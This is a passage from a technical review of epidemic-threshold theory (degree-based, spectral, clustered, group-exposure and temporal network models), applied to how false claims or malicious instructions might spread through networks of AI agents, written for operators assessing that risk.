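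In a directed network, a contagion reaches agents through their incoming links and leaves through their outgoing ones, so the mean product of in-degree and out-degree replaces $\langle k^2\rangle$. A hub therefore helps a contagion spread most when it both reads from many agents and writes to many. If in-degree and out-degree are uncorrelated, so that agents with many readers don't read more than others do, the formula reduces to the well-mixed one.

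### The SIR version

Newman derived the corresponding SIR threshold from percolation. As before, the link back to the infecting node does not count, so the critical transmissibility is

$$T_c = \frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle - \langle k\rangle}.$$

This is 0.028 in the example. With $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, the transmissibility is 0.091, so $R$ is 3.2. For a large random network with the same mix of degrees, Newman's equations give a final outbreak size of about 15 per cent. The well-mixed SIR formula gives 95 per cent at the same $R$.

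### Networks whose threshold vanishes

Much of the theory concerns power-law networks, in which the share of nodes with $k$ links is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 3$, nodes with 20 links are one eighth as common as nodes with 10. Larger networks of this kind contain larger hubs. If $\gamma$ is between 2 and 3, the mean degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but the mean squared degree grows without limit. The degree-based threshold therefore falls towards zero, and in an infinite network any contagion, however weak, could spread.

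Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed this as an explanation of why computer viruses lingered for months while infecting few machines. They simulated networks with $\gamma = 3$ and up to 8.5 million nodes and found no threshold. They also found that the infected share falls very steeply as transmission weakens. For a network in which every node has at least three links, their approximate formula for the infected share is

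$$2e^{-\mu/(3\beta)}.$$

This gives a prevalence of 7 per cent at $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, 0.25 per cent at 0.05, and three nodes in a million at 0.025. In a network of 1,000 agents, three in a million means no infected agents. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, say the danger of having no threshold is "fortunately balanced" by the low prevalence.

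If $\gamma$ is above 3, the mean squared degree stays finite and the degree-based threshold stays above zero. The review *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) still gives 3 as the dividing line. This rule is correct for the SIR model on large random networks, but it fails for the SIS model with fixed links because of an effect that the degree-based equations cannot represent.

### The spectral threshold

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, kept track of each node separately instead of grouping nodes by degree. They first published the model in 2003. In continuous time, if $p_j$ is the probability that node $j$ is infected and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise,

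$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \beta(1-p_i)\sum_j A_{ij}p_j - \mu p_i.$$

When all the probabilities are small, the fastest-growing pattern of infection grows at the rate $\beta\rho(A) - \mu$. This gives the spectral threshold already mentioned,

$$\frac{\beta}{\mu} = \frac{1}{\rho(A)}.$$

The equation ignores correlations between neighbours' states, but this can only make it overstate the spread. The true rate at which $j$ infects $i$ depends on the probability that $j$ is infected while $i$ is susceptible. The equation instead uses the probability that $j$ is infected, which is always at least as large.

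When $\beta/\mu$ is below $1/\rho(A)$, the expected number of infected agents must therefore eventually shrink exponentially on any fixed undirected network with constant rates. If $\beta/\mu$ is 80 per cent of this threshold and all 1,000 agents start out infected, the expected number still infected falls below one within 35 average infection durations. Keeping $\beta/\mu$ below the degree-based threshold does not guarantee such a decline. A large outbreak does not necessarily follow when $\beta/\mu$ is above $1/\rho(A)$.

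### Where the two formulas disagree

The degree-based formula assumes that links join nodes at random. In the 1,000-agent example, each hub would then have about 34 of its 100 links to other hubs, but there are only 19 other hubs. So $\rho(A)$ cannot be near 36.4. It is roughly 16 if the hubs have no links to each other and roughly 26 if they are all linked to each other.

| Formula | Threshold for $\beta/\mu$ | $R$ at $\beta/\mu = 0.1$ |
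|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.169 | 0.59 |
| Degree-based, SIS | 0.027 | 3.64 |
| Degree-based, SIR | 0.029 | 3.2 |
| Spectral | 0.038 to 0.063 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

At $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, every formula except the well-mixed one puts the system above threshold. At 0.035, the degree-based SIS formula gives $R = 1.27$, although the system is below the spectral threshold and the contagion is therefore guaranteed to die out. At 0.05, whether the system is above the spectral threshold depends on how the hubs are linked to each other, which an operator cannot tell from a list of how many links each agent has.

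The degree-based formula can also make a network look safer than it is. Suppose 100,000 agents have four links each and one coordinator has 600. The coordinator hardly changes the averages, so $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$ is only 4.9. *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks* (Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for the largest eigenvalue when an otherwise regular network has a single hub and no short loops. Here it gives $\rho(A) \approx 24.6$. At $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, the degree-based $R$ is 0.49 and the spectral $R$ is 2.5.

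Measured networks show such gaps too. For a network of 40,421 scientists linked by joint papers, Goltsev and colleagues report $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle = 27.4$ but $\rho(A) = 51.3$, so the spectral threshold is about half the degree-based one. Well-connected scientists tend to write papers with each other, which raises $\rho(A)$. For a karate club with 34 members, the figures are 7.8 and 6.7, so the spectral threshold is higher than the degree-based one. The best-connected club members are mostly linked to people with few links, which lowers $\rho(A)$.

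### Whether a hub can sustain a contagion in the whole network

The coordinator example raises the question of what happens between the two thresholds. A single hub can keep a contagion going by exchanging it with its neighbours. While infected, a hub with $k$ links infects roughly $k\beta/\mu$ neighbours, and each of them reinfects it with a probability of roughly $\beta/\mu$. The exchange sustains itself if $k(\beta/\mu)^2$ exceeds one, that is, if

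$$\frac{\beta}{\mu} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

This critical value is 0.1 for a hub with 100 links and 0.04 for one with 600.

Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, used this mechanism to prove that the SIS threshold is zero in the limit of large power-law networks, even with $\gamma$ above 3. They assumed random wiring and at least three links per node. The proof has three main steps:

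- A contagion around a hub with $k$ links very probably lasts for at least $e^{k(\beta/\mu)^2/10}$ average infection durations, once $k(\beta/\mu)^2$ is large.
- Any two hubs are only a short distance apart, since the longest distance in such a network grows with the logarithm of its size. A hub that is still active can therefore restart one that has died out, long before it dies out itself.
- As a result, more than three quarters of the largest hubs stay active for an extremely long time, and they keep infecting the rest of the network.

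The infected share of all nodes then stays above some positive level for a time that grows almost exponentially with network size. That level can be very low. Chatterjee and Durrett show that for $\gamma = 4$ and weak transmission, it is between the third and fifth powers of $\beta/\mu$. Cutting transmission tenfold therefore cuts the infected share by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, attributed the missing threshold to the largest hub alone. They argued that it acts as a permanent source of infection because its neighbours have other neighbours to infect. They simulated networks with $\gamma = 3.5$ and $\beta/\mu$ below the degree-based threshold of 0.138. Once the largest hub had more than $(\mu/\beta)^2$ links, the number of infected nodes grew in proportion to the whole network, not just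 the hub's neighbourhood. For $\gamma$ below 5/2, however, the largest hub does not set the threshold, and the spectral and degree-based formulas roughly agree. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2011), in *Competing activation mechanisms in epidemics on networks*, argue that a network's densely linked core can also sustain a contagion.

Goltsev and colleagues objected that a contagion just above the spectral threshold may stay localised, infecting a hub and some nodes near it but only a negligible share of the network. They solved the node-by-node equations for a network of 100,000 nodes with $\gamma = 4$, a mean degree of 10, a largest hub of 323 links and a spectral radius of 18.5. By their formula, a contagion 10 per cent above the spectral threshold infects only about 17 nodes at a time. The contagion begins to reach the wider network about 20 per cent above the threshold, and the change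 is gradual.

The coordinator with 600 links is a similar case. At $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's equations for a hub and its neighbours give about 45 infected neighbours at any time. Away from the hub, each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so only a tiny share of the 100,000 agents ever hold the claim at once. The spectral formula correctly predicts that the claim can persist, and the degree-based formula that it cannot take over the population. An operator who wants to know whether a malicious instruction will disappear needs the spectral formula, but the degree-based one might be enough for an operator who cares only about a population-wide failure.

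A single very strong link can have the same effect as many links. Goltsev and colleagues weighted each link between scientists by how closely the pair had collaborated, and found that the contagion localised on two scientists with only 37 and 28 co-authors. The link between them had a weight of 34.3, compared with an average of 0.51. Two agents that exchange messages far more often than the rest could likewise keep reinfecting each other.

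Researchers still disagreed about whether separate hubs can reinfect each other in networks where they are rarely direct neighbours. According to *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013), which takes the opposing view, Lee and colleagues held that distant hubs cannot. If so, the contagion would fade slowly around each hub, and a true threshold would exist at some higher value.

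Boguñá and colleagues replied by calculating how often an infected hub infects another through a chain of ordinary nodes. Each additional step multiplies the rate by $\beta/(\beta+\mu)$. At $\beta/\mu = 0.1$ that factor is 1/11, so a hub infects another hub four links away about once in 13,000 average infection durations. However, the contagion's lifetime around a hub grows exponentially with the hub's degree. In a power-law network, the largest degree grows faster than the logarithm of network size, while distances between nodes grow only with that logarithm. In a large enough network, the contagion therefore lasts long enough around hubs for them to reinfect each other, and the threshold vanishes. The argument depends on short paths, so a finite threshold can remain if distances grow faster than the largest degree, as in some networks without long-range links.

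In their simulations with $\gamma = 3.5$ and $\gamma = 4$, the threshold fell as networks grew and was close to the upper limit they had calculated. Lee and colleagues responded in *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2013) that this kind of stability analysis does not always give the true threshold, which could still be finite. In *Reply to Lee et al. comment* (2014), Boguñá and colleagues added that the contagion can travel between hubs only by infecting the nodes in the chains that connect them, so activity is not confined to hubs.

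Chatterjee and Durrett proved that the threshold vanishes on the random networks they studied, by showing that a positive share of the whole network is infected. Goltsev and colleagues' result is compatible with this because the proof holds $\beta/\mu$ fixed as the network grows without limit, whereas localisation concerns a network of a given size with $\beta/\mu$ only slightly above $1/\rho(A)$. Agent networks have a given size, so localisation is more relevant to most operators.

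### Why SIS and SIR differ

All of these arguments depend on neighbours reinfecting the hub, which cannot happen in the SIR model. At $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, a coordinator with 600 links still infects about 55 neighbours on average, but then it recovers permanently.

Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, claimed that the largest eigenvalue sets the threshold for a wide range of models, including SIR. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this on random networks of three sizes with $\gamma = 4.5$. The eigenvalue formula put the threshold between 0.057 and 0.112, falling as the network grew, while the degree-based SIR formula gave 0.31 for every size. The simulations agreed much better with the degree-based formula, and the threshold stayed finite. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conjectured more generally that the threshold vanishes in models that allow a contagion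 to persist and stays finite in models that do not.

The same network can have very different thresholds depending on what happens to an agent after it recovers. A coordinator can sustain a false claim indefinitely if agents can pick it up again, but the coordinator matters much less if recovery is permanent, as in the SIR model. The spectral threshold is still a valid guarantee in that case, because permanent recovery can only reduce spread, but it may be several times lower than necessary.

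### How large a network has to be

A vanishing threshold is one that approaches zero as the network grows toward infinite size. The review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that a finite power-law network has a positive threshold. Lucas (2012), in *Exact mean field dynamics for epidemic-like processes on heterogeneous networks*, notes that "no epidemic threshold" is often casual shorthand for a threshold that falls rapidly as the network grows.

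The threshold can fall slowly as the network grows. In a network with $\gamma = 3$, at least three links per node, and a largest hub with about $3\sqrt{N}$ links, the degree-based threshold is about $2/(3\ln N)$. That is 0.10 for 1,000 nodes and 0.05 for a million, while the well-mixed formula gives 0.17 at both sizes. Although this type of network is a well-known example of one without a threshold, at 1,000 agents its hubs lower the threshold by less than half from the well-mixed value.

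For larger $\gamma$, the SIS threshold falls as one over the square root of the largest degree. With $\gamma = 4.5$, the threshold halves only when the network becomes 128 times as large. How long a contagion lasts around a single hub depends strongly on the hub's size. At $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, Chatterjee and Durrett's lower bound is about 22,000 average infection durations for a hub with 10,000 links, but only about one for a hub with 100. A contagion might last longer than that around the smaller hub, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

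In a small network, the threshold can be higher than the degree-based formula predicts, as Boguñá and colleagues found in their smallest simulated networks. They attribute this to an infected node having one fewer neighbour to infect, because the neighbour it caught the contagion from is usually still infected. The SIR formula accounts for this and predicts a slightly higher threshold, which stayed above the measured SIS threshold at every network size they tested.

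The degree of the largest hub also varies a lot between networks with the same size and $\gamma$. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that with $\gamma$ above 3 this variation does not average out as networks grow. At the same value of $\beta/\mu$, some networks of a million nodes were below their threshold and others above it. An operator who knows only the power-law exponent of an agent network therefore can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. The operator needs the actual links, or at least the degree of the largest hub. $\rho(A)$ is at least the square root of that degree, so one hub with 2,500 links rules out the spectral guarantee for any $\beta/\mu$ above 0.02.

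The spectral results also assume that a hub keeps the same neighbours long enough to be reinfected by them. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras considered their finding of limited interest for human disease because people's contacts change quickly. If an agent's contacts change much faster than it recovers, the degree-based formula describes the SIS model better, and the threshold is again above zero for $\gamma$ above 3.

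## Theory: clustered networks and ideas that need repeated exposure

The degree-based formulas assume that two neighbours of an infected agent are rarely linked to each other. In a clustered network they often are, so a contagion often reaches the same agents again. This repetition slows a simple contagion, in which each exposure acts independently, but a complex contagion depends on it because agents adopt the idea only after repeated exposure.

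### How a triangle wastes transmissions

Suppose agents A, B and C are all linked to each other, and A picks up a false claim that spreads as in the SIR model and crosses each link with probability $T$. A infects $2T$ of the other two directly, on average. The link between B and C matters only if exactly one of them caught the claim from A, which has probability $2T(1-T)$. The expected number of infections is therefore

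$$2T + 2T^2(1-T).$$

At $T = 0.5$ this is 1.25. If B and C were each linked to a fresh agent instead of to each other, the expected number would be $2T + 2T^2 = 1.5$. Fresh agents would also have more unused links of their own.

Newman (2009), in *Random graphs with clustering*, and Miller (2009), in *Percolation in clustered networks*, independently found a way to calculate thresholds on networks with many triangles. They gave each node a number of single links and a number of triangles, and joined both kinds at random. Triangles in such a network almost never share a link, so each triangle can be treated as a single unit of spread. If every node belongs to $t$ triangles and has no other links, a newly infected node has $t-1$ triangles left to infect, and

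$$R = (t-1)\left[2T + 2T^2(1-T)\right].$$

If each agent belongs to two triangles, it has four links and the threshold is $T_c = 0.403$, compared with one third when the four links are arranged at random. The well-mixed estimate, $R = 4T$, is 1.6 at the clustered network's threshold. At $T = 0.36$, a large outbreak is impossible in the clustered network but would reach 27 per cent of the agents in the random one. At $T = 0.5$, large outbreaks are possible in both, and would reach 75 per cent of the agents in the clustered network and 85 per cent in the random one.

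### Misleading comparisons

In Newman's own example, clustering seems to have the opposite effect. Newman raised the clustering while keeping the average number of links per node at two. When a fifth of the pairs of nodes that share a neighbour are linked to each other, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.445. Newman attributed the fall to the extra paths that triangles provide.

Miller's formulas point to uneven degrees as the cause instead. Each triangle adds two links to a node at once, so degrees vary more in the clustered network, which lowers the threshold. A network with exactly the same degrees but no triangles has a threshold of 0.400, so the triangles themselves raise the threshold.

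Matching the degrees is not always enough either. In one of Miller's networks, equal numbers of nodes have two, four and six links, and all the links of the six-link nodes are in triangles. These nodes therefore tend to be linked to each other, which also helps a contagion spread. To account for this, Miller compared the network with one that has the same tendency but no triangles.

| Network | $T_c$ with triangles | No triangles, same degrees and degree correlations | No triangles, same degrees | Well-mixed |
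|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four links each | 0.403 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Newman's example | 0.445 | 0.382 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Miller's example | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.273 | 0.250 |

Triangles raise the threshold in every row compared with the second column, and Miller proved this in general for networks of this type. The well-mixed threshold can still be too high or too low, because clustering raises the true threshold while uneven degrees lower it. Clustering also reduces the final size of the contagion. In Newman's example, a contagion that crosses every link reaches 67 per cent of the nodes, compared with 80 per cent in a random graph with the same average degree.

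### Overlapping triangles

If a node with $k$ links has local clustering above $1/(k-1)$, some of its triangles must share links. In *Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties* (2006), Serrano and Boguñá called clustering below this level weak and clustering above it strong. In their calculations and simulations, weak clustering raised the threshold and strong clustering lowered it.

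In one test, Serrano and Boguñá removed links at random from power-law networks with $\gamma = 3.5$. The unclustered network lost its giant component when 40 per cent of the links were gone. The strongly clustered network shrank faster at first, but a small connected part survived much heavier losses. They traced this to k-cores, groups in which every node has at least $k$ links to others in the group. The strongly clustered network had cores up to $k = 7$, while the unclustered one had none above 2. They found the same pattern among 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP who had vouched for each other's keys. They concluded that real clustered networks are more prone to outbreaks than unclustered ones, but that the outbreaks are smaller.

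This doesn't show that overlapping triangles help a contagion. In *Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks*, Serrano and Boguñá explain that strong clustering brings degree correlations, since a hub's neighbours can be densely linked only if they have many links themselves. Miller's objection therefore applies. *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks* (2009) avoids the problem by giving every node the same degree, and finds that even high clustering then raises the threshold. An operator with a strongly clustered network would face both effects, and so couldn't tell from the average clustering whether the threshold had risen or fallen. In infinite power-law networks with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, Serrano and Boguñá found that clustering of either kind leaves the threshold at zero.

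### Communities

Clustering often comes from communities, which are groups with many links inside and few between them. Suppose agents work in teams of five, and each agent is linked to its four teammates and one randomly chosen agent outside the team. If all five links were random, the threshold would be $T_c = 0.25$. With teams it is about 0.37, because a contagion can leave a team only through its five outside links.

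At $T = 0.3$, the well-mixed estimate is $R = 1.5$, but each newly infected team infects only 0.63 other teams on average, so a claim cannot spread through the population. It still reaches about three of the five agents in the team where it starts. If each agent had two outside links instead of one, each infected team would infect about 1.6 others, enough for a claim to spread through the population. *Hierarchical Configuration Model* (2015) extends this kind of calculation to communities of any shape, but finding the final size requires a separate calculation for every shape, so an operator would need to know how the agents in each team are linked.

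### Watts's cascade condition

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) analysed contagions in which a node adopts once a share $\phi$ of its neighbours have adopted. On a large, sparse random network, a single adopter's neighbours almost never have a second adopter next to them. The contagion can therefore start only through nodes that adopt after one neighbour does, which Watts called vulnerable. A node with $k$ links is vulnerable if $\phi \le 1/k$, so at $\phi = 0.2$ the vulnerable nodes are those with five links or fewer.

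A single adopter can set off a system-wide cascade if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component of their own. If $\rho_k$ is the share of nodes with $k$ links that are vulnerable, Watts's cascade condition is

$$\sum_k k(k-1)\rho_k P(k) > \langle k\rangle.$$

Replacing $\rho_k$ with a constant $T$ gives Newman's SIR threshold. Unlike $T$, $\rho_k$ falls as $k$ rises, so extra links connect the vulnerable nodes but also make fewer nodes vulnerable. For a random graph with $\phi = 0.2$, the condition holds only if the mean degree is between about 1.02 and 5.8. Raising the mean from five links per agent to six would therefore prevent such cascades, whereas more links always help a simple contagion whose transmissibility stays the same. Hubs also help a simple contagion but hinder these cascades. A coordinator that reads 600 agents adopts only after 120 of them have, and Watts found that more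 uneven degrees make a network less vulnerable.

The condition also explains why the contagion in Porter and Gleeson's example barely spread in simulations. Every node needed two active neighbours, so no node was vulnerable.

If a network of ordinary size fails Watts's cascade condition, that is only weak evidence that it is safe from cascades. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulated cascades well inside the region where Watts's theory predicts none. A cascade that fills one cluster of vulnerable nodes can give a more resistant node the second or third adopting neighbor it needs, and that node may then spread the cascade to another cluster. Watts found that cascades were rare but enormous just inside the upper limit on mean degree, so a long period without one would be little evidence of how the network will respond to the next shock.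 According to *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), clustering enlarges cascades for some range of mean degrees and shrinks them outside it.

### Long links that stop a contagion

Random links create shortcuts between distant parts of a network, and a few of them greatly speed up a simple contagion. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that the same links can stop a complex contagion, which they define as one that requires exposure to more than one source. Hearing a claim three times from one agent therefore counts as one exposure.

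A simple example is a ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side. Suppose each agent adopts a file-naming convention once two of its neighbours use it, and two adjacent agents already do. The next agent along is linked to both, so it adopts the convention. The one after that is then linked to two adopters, so it adopts too, and the convention spreads around the whole ring.

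Replacing one local link with a link to a random agent would give a simple contagion a shortcut, but it doesn't help the convention spread, because the agent at the far end has only one adopting neighbour. Centola and Macy calculate that three links must connect the same two neighbourhoods before the convention can cross between them. Each local link removed from this ring also leaves a gap that the convention cannot pass.

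In simulations on a grid of 40,000 nodes with eight neighbours each, a moderate number of random links sped up complex contagions that needed few sources. But beyond a critical share of random links, the contagion went from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

The ring also shows how a well-mixed estimate can be wrong in both directions on one network. Take 1,000 agents with four links each:

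| Contagion | Well-mixed estimate | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, one initial agent, $T = 0.5$ | $R = 2$; a large outbreak reaches 80 per cent | At most 17 agents on average |
| Complex, two adjacent initial agents, two sources needed | About 0.02 further adoptions in the first round | All 1,000 agents |

The estimate greatly overstates the risk from the simple contagion and greatly understates the risk from the complex one. A ring is an extreme case, and its long distances contribute to these errors along with its triangles. Still, dividing agents into tight teams to contain malicious instructions could make it easier for a shared false belief to take hold.

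Centola and Macy's argument depends on how strictly agents require a second source. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes instead that long links speed up the contagion when agents sometimes adopt with too few adopting neighbours, because one such adoption at the far end of a link can start a new local cluster. This result may well apply to language models, whose outputs vary from run to run.

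### Centola's experiment

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the two views on people. Centola recruited 1,528 participants through health websites and assigned each to a place in an artificial network of anonymous "health buddies". Each of the six trials compared a clustered network with a randomly rewired version in which everyone had the same number of buddies. The networks had 98, 128 or 144 members, each with six or eight buddies.

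The behaviour was registering for an online health forum that nobody outside the study could see. One seed in each network sent the first invitations, and whenever a participant registered, that person's buddies received a message. After three weeks, the results were:

| | Clustered networks | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average share that registered | 53.77% | 38.26% |
| Average time between registrations, from the reported rates | About 1 hour | About 4.3 hours |

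A second message from a different buddy made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller additional effect. More than 30 per cent of those who registered after two messages returned to the forum, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of those who registered after one.

The paired networks had identical degrees, so hubs cannot explain the difference. The experiment supports the claim that clustering helps this kind of behaviour spread, but not the stronger claim that random links stop it, since more than a third of people in the random networks registered. Some registered after a single message, so the behaviour did not strictly require two sources. Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for behaviours that require more from people than a free registration does. How language-model agents respond to a second source has to be measured separately.

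### Group exposure and two stable outcomes

Agents can also persuade each other as a group, as when two agents in a shared chat agree on a claim in front of a third. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, added such exposures to the SIS model. An infected neighbour can pass on the contagion along a link as usual. A susceptible node in a group of three also faces an extra chance of infection if both of the others are infected. In a well-mixed population, with time measured in average infection durations, the infected share $i$ changes as

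$$\frac{di}{dt} = -i + \lambda i(1-i) + \lambda_\Delta i^2(1-i).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the ordinary reproduction number for spread along links, and $\lambda_\Delta$ measures the strength of group exposure. The group term contains $i^2$ because two members must be infected at once. This term is negligible when very few are infected, so a single case still dies out if $\lambda$ is below one.

If $\lambda_\Delta$ is above one, however, a contagion that is already common can sustain itself at values of $\lambda$ down to

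$$\lambda_c = 2\sqrt{\lambda_\Delta} - \lambda_\Delta.$$

With $\lambda_\Delta = 2.5$, this is 0.66. At $\lambda = 0.75$ the equation has two stable outcomes, no infection and half the population infected, separated by a critical mass of 20 per cent. A false claim that starts with 15 per cent of agents fades, while one that starts with 25 per cent, perhaps because they all read the same corrupted file, grows until half hold it. No single threshold describes this system, because the outcome depends on $\lambda$, $\lambda_\Delta$ and the share infected at the start.

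The contagion also gives less warning than a simple one. A simple SIS contagion settles at a very low level just above its threshold, but here the lowest sustainable level is 37 per cent, so a small change in transmission can produce a large jump. Reversing the change may not undo the jump. If an operator reduced $\lambda$ from 1.1 to 0.75 after an outbreak, new claims would die out but the old one would persist. To remove it, the operator would have to reduce $\lambda$ below 0.66 or correct agents until fewer than 20 per cent held the claim.

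Iacopini and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 2,000 nodes, where a contagion died out if it started with 1 per cent of nodes infected but persisted if it started with 40 per cent. They also found it on networks modelled on recorded face-to-face contacts in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. When group exposure was weaker ($\lambda_\Delta = 0.8$), the jump disappeared and the usual threshold returned. The review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024) describes jumps and multiple stable outcomes in several other models of group contagion.

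A signal visible to everyone, such as a count of adopters, can have a similar effect. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) finds that, with such a signal, separate conditions determine whether a contagion starts locally, whether it jumps to a large share of the population and whether it persists.

### Simple contagions that look complex

A sudden jump in the number of infected agents does not prove that agents need several sources. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, studied pairs of simple contagions that help each other spread. Suppose agents that hold two related false claims pass on the first one $\alpha$ times as readily as agents that hold only the first. If a share $x$ of the first claim's holders also hold the second, the average transmission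 rate of the first is

$$\beta\left[1 + (\alpha-1)x\right].$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the rate triples as $x$ rises from zero to one half. Someone who tracked only the first claim would see its transmission rate rise as it became more common, as it would if agents needed reinforcement. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues showed that the two explanations can produce exactly the same curve in a well-mixed population. In simulations on clustered networks of 10,000 nodes, they also counted how many infectious neighbours each node had when it became infected. These counts distinguished both kinds of contagion from simple contagion, but not from each other.

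*One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025), a review of interacting contagions, raises the same problem for any attempt to measure reinforcement without controlling for everything else that is spreading. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues could tell interacting from independent contagions in simulated outbreaks by checking whether the fitted transmission rate stayed constant as the infected share changed. An operator may not need to know why the rate rises with the infected share, because the rise is enough to show that a threshold based on a constant rate does not apply.

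This check needs data from a period when many agents were infected, which an operator who has seen only small outbreaks will not have. The operator may also be unable to see the second contagion. *Simplicially driven simple contagion* (Lucas, Iacopini and colleagues, 2022) models a simple contagion whose spread depends on a behaviour that people adopt through group exposure. When the behaviour's influence was strong enough, the simple contagion also had sudden jumps and two stable outcomes, even though a single source was enough to transmit it.

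## Theory: contacts that change over time or in response to spread

The formulas for hubs and clusters assume fixed contacts, but real contacts start and stop. If contacts change independently of the contagion, the threshold depends on their order and timing. If they change in response to the contagion, an established outbreak may persist on a network where any new outbreak would die out.

### Paths that a static map invents

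Suppose agents A and B exchange messages every morning, and B and C every afternoon. Within one day, information can travel from A to C through B, but not from C to A, because each contact on a route must come later than the one before. A route that meets this condition is called time-respecting. A static map of the same contacts shows a route in both directions.

A false claim that starts with C can still reach A the next morning, but only if B holds it overnight. *The Structure of Spreading on Temporal Networks* (Henderson, Kivelä and Karsai, 2026) therefore counts only routes on which every wait is shorter than the time a node stays infected. If B's memory is cleared each evening, there is never a route from C to A.

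### A threshold that respects the order of contacts

Valdano, Ferreri and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical computation of the epidemic threshold on temporal networks*, derived an SIS threshold for any recorded sequence of contacts. They divide the record into $T$ steps, such as days, and write $A_t$ for the matrix of links active in step $t$. In each step an infected node infects each current neighbour with probability $\beta$ and recovers with probability $\mu$. If the sequence repeats, the threshold is the value of $\beta$ at which

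$$\rho(P) = 1, \qquad P = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left[(1-\mu)I + \beta A_t\right],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each factor covers the two ways a contagion can get through a step, by staying where it is or by crossing an active link. Multiplying the factors in order counts only time-respecting routes. For the three agents, with one step for the morning and one for the afternoon,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} (1-\mu)^2 & (1-\mu)\beta & \beta^2 \\ (1-\mu)\beta & (1-\mu)^2 & (1-\mu)\beta \\ 0 & (1-\mu)\beta & (1-\mu)^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

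Each row is the agent where the claim starts, and each column is the agent where it ends up. The entry from A to C is $\beta^2$, and the entry from C to A is zero.

A static map can go wrong in two ways here. It treats both links as always active, although each is active half the time, and it ignores their order. Giving each link a weight of one half corrects only the first error:

| Recovery probability per step | Threshold with order | Links weighted by time active | Links always active |
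|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.283 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.354 |

Three agents are too few to sustain a contagion, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic. Most of the error comes from treating the links as always active. Ignoring the order of contacts matters more when agents recover quickly, because fewer of them hold the claim long enough to pass it on at a later contact.

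Like the static spectral threshold, this formula ignores correlations between neighbours' states. It also needs a record of who contacted whom and when, and repeating a short record can create transmission routes that never existed. If the three agents followed their timetable for only one day, the calculation would still include a route for C's claim to reach A on a second morning.

### Agents that differ in how active they are

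Perra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2012), in *Activity driven modeling of time varying networks*, found a threshold that needs no map at all. Each node $i$ becomes active at a rate $a_i$ and contacts $m$ nodes chosen at random. These contacts end after one step, and the contagion can cross them in either direction. If $R$ is the well-mixed reproduction number, calculated from the average contact rate, the contagion spreads when

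$$R > \frac{2\langle a\rangle}{\langle a\rangle + \sqrt{\langle a^2\rangle}}.$$

If all agents are equally active, the right-hand side is 1. If instead 98 per cent of agents start one conversation an hour and 2 per cent start 25, then $\langle a\rangle = 1.48$ and $\langle a^2\rangle = 13.48$, and the threshold falls to 0.57. A claim with a well-mixed $R$ of 0.7 can therefore spread.

Adding up everyone's contacts over a day and applying the degree-based formula would give an even lower threshold, about 0.44. That formula assumes busy agents tend to be linked to each other, but in Perra and colleagues' model even the busiest agents choose partners at random, so they mostly talk to ordinary agents.

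A map of accumulated contacts also depends on how long the data collection lasts. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes simulations that give a lower threshold the longer contacts accumulate, even though the nodes' behaviour stays the same. By contrast, Perra and colleagues found that the distribution of activity rates hardly changed with the length of the observation window in records of scientific collaborations, Twitter messages and film casts.

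### How bursts slow or speed a contagion

People often send messages in bursts separated by long gaps. *Small But Slow World* (Karsai, Kivelä and colleagues, 2010) simulated a contagion on records of 306 million calls among 4.6 million mobile phone users, first with the original call times and then with the times shuffled to remove the bursts. The contagion spread more slowly with the original times. Infected users never recovered in this model, so it has no threshold and the result concerns only speed.

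The slowdown comes from long silences. Suppose two agents exchange ten messages every ten hours. Nine of them come six minutes after the previous one, and the tenth comes after a silence of 9.1 hours. If one agent picks up a false claim from someone else at a random moment, that moment probably falls in the silence, and the average wait for the next message is 4.1 hours. If the messages came at random times with the same average rate, the average wait would be one hour.

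Henderson and colleagues show how such waits change the threshold. In their model a node stays infected for a fixed time $d$. For contacts that always transmit,

$$R = F(d)\,R_{\text{static}},$$

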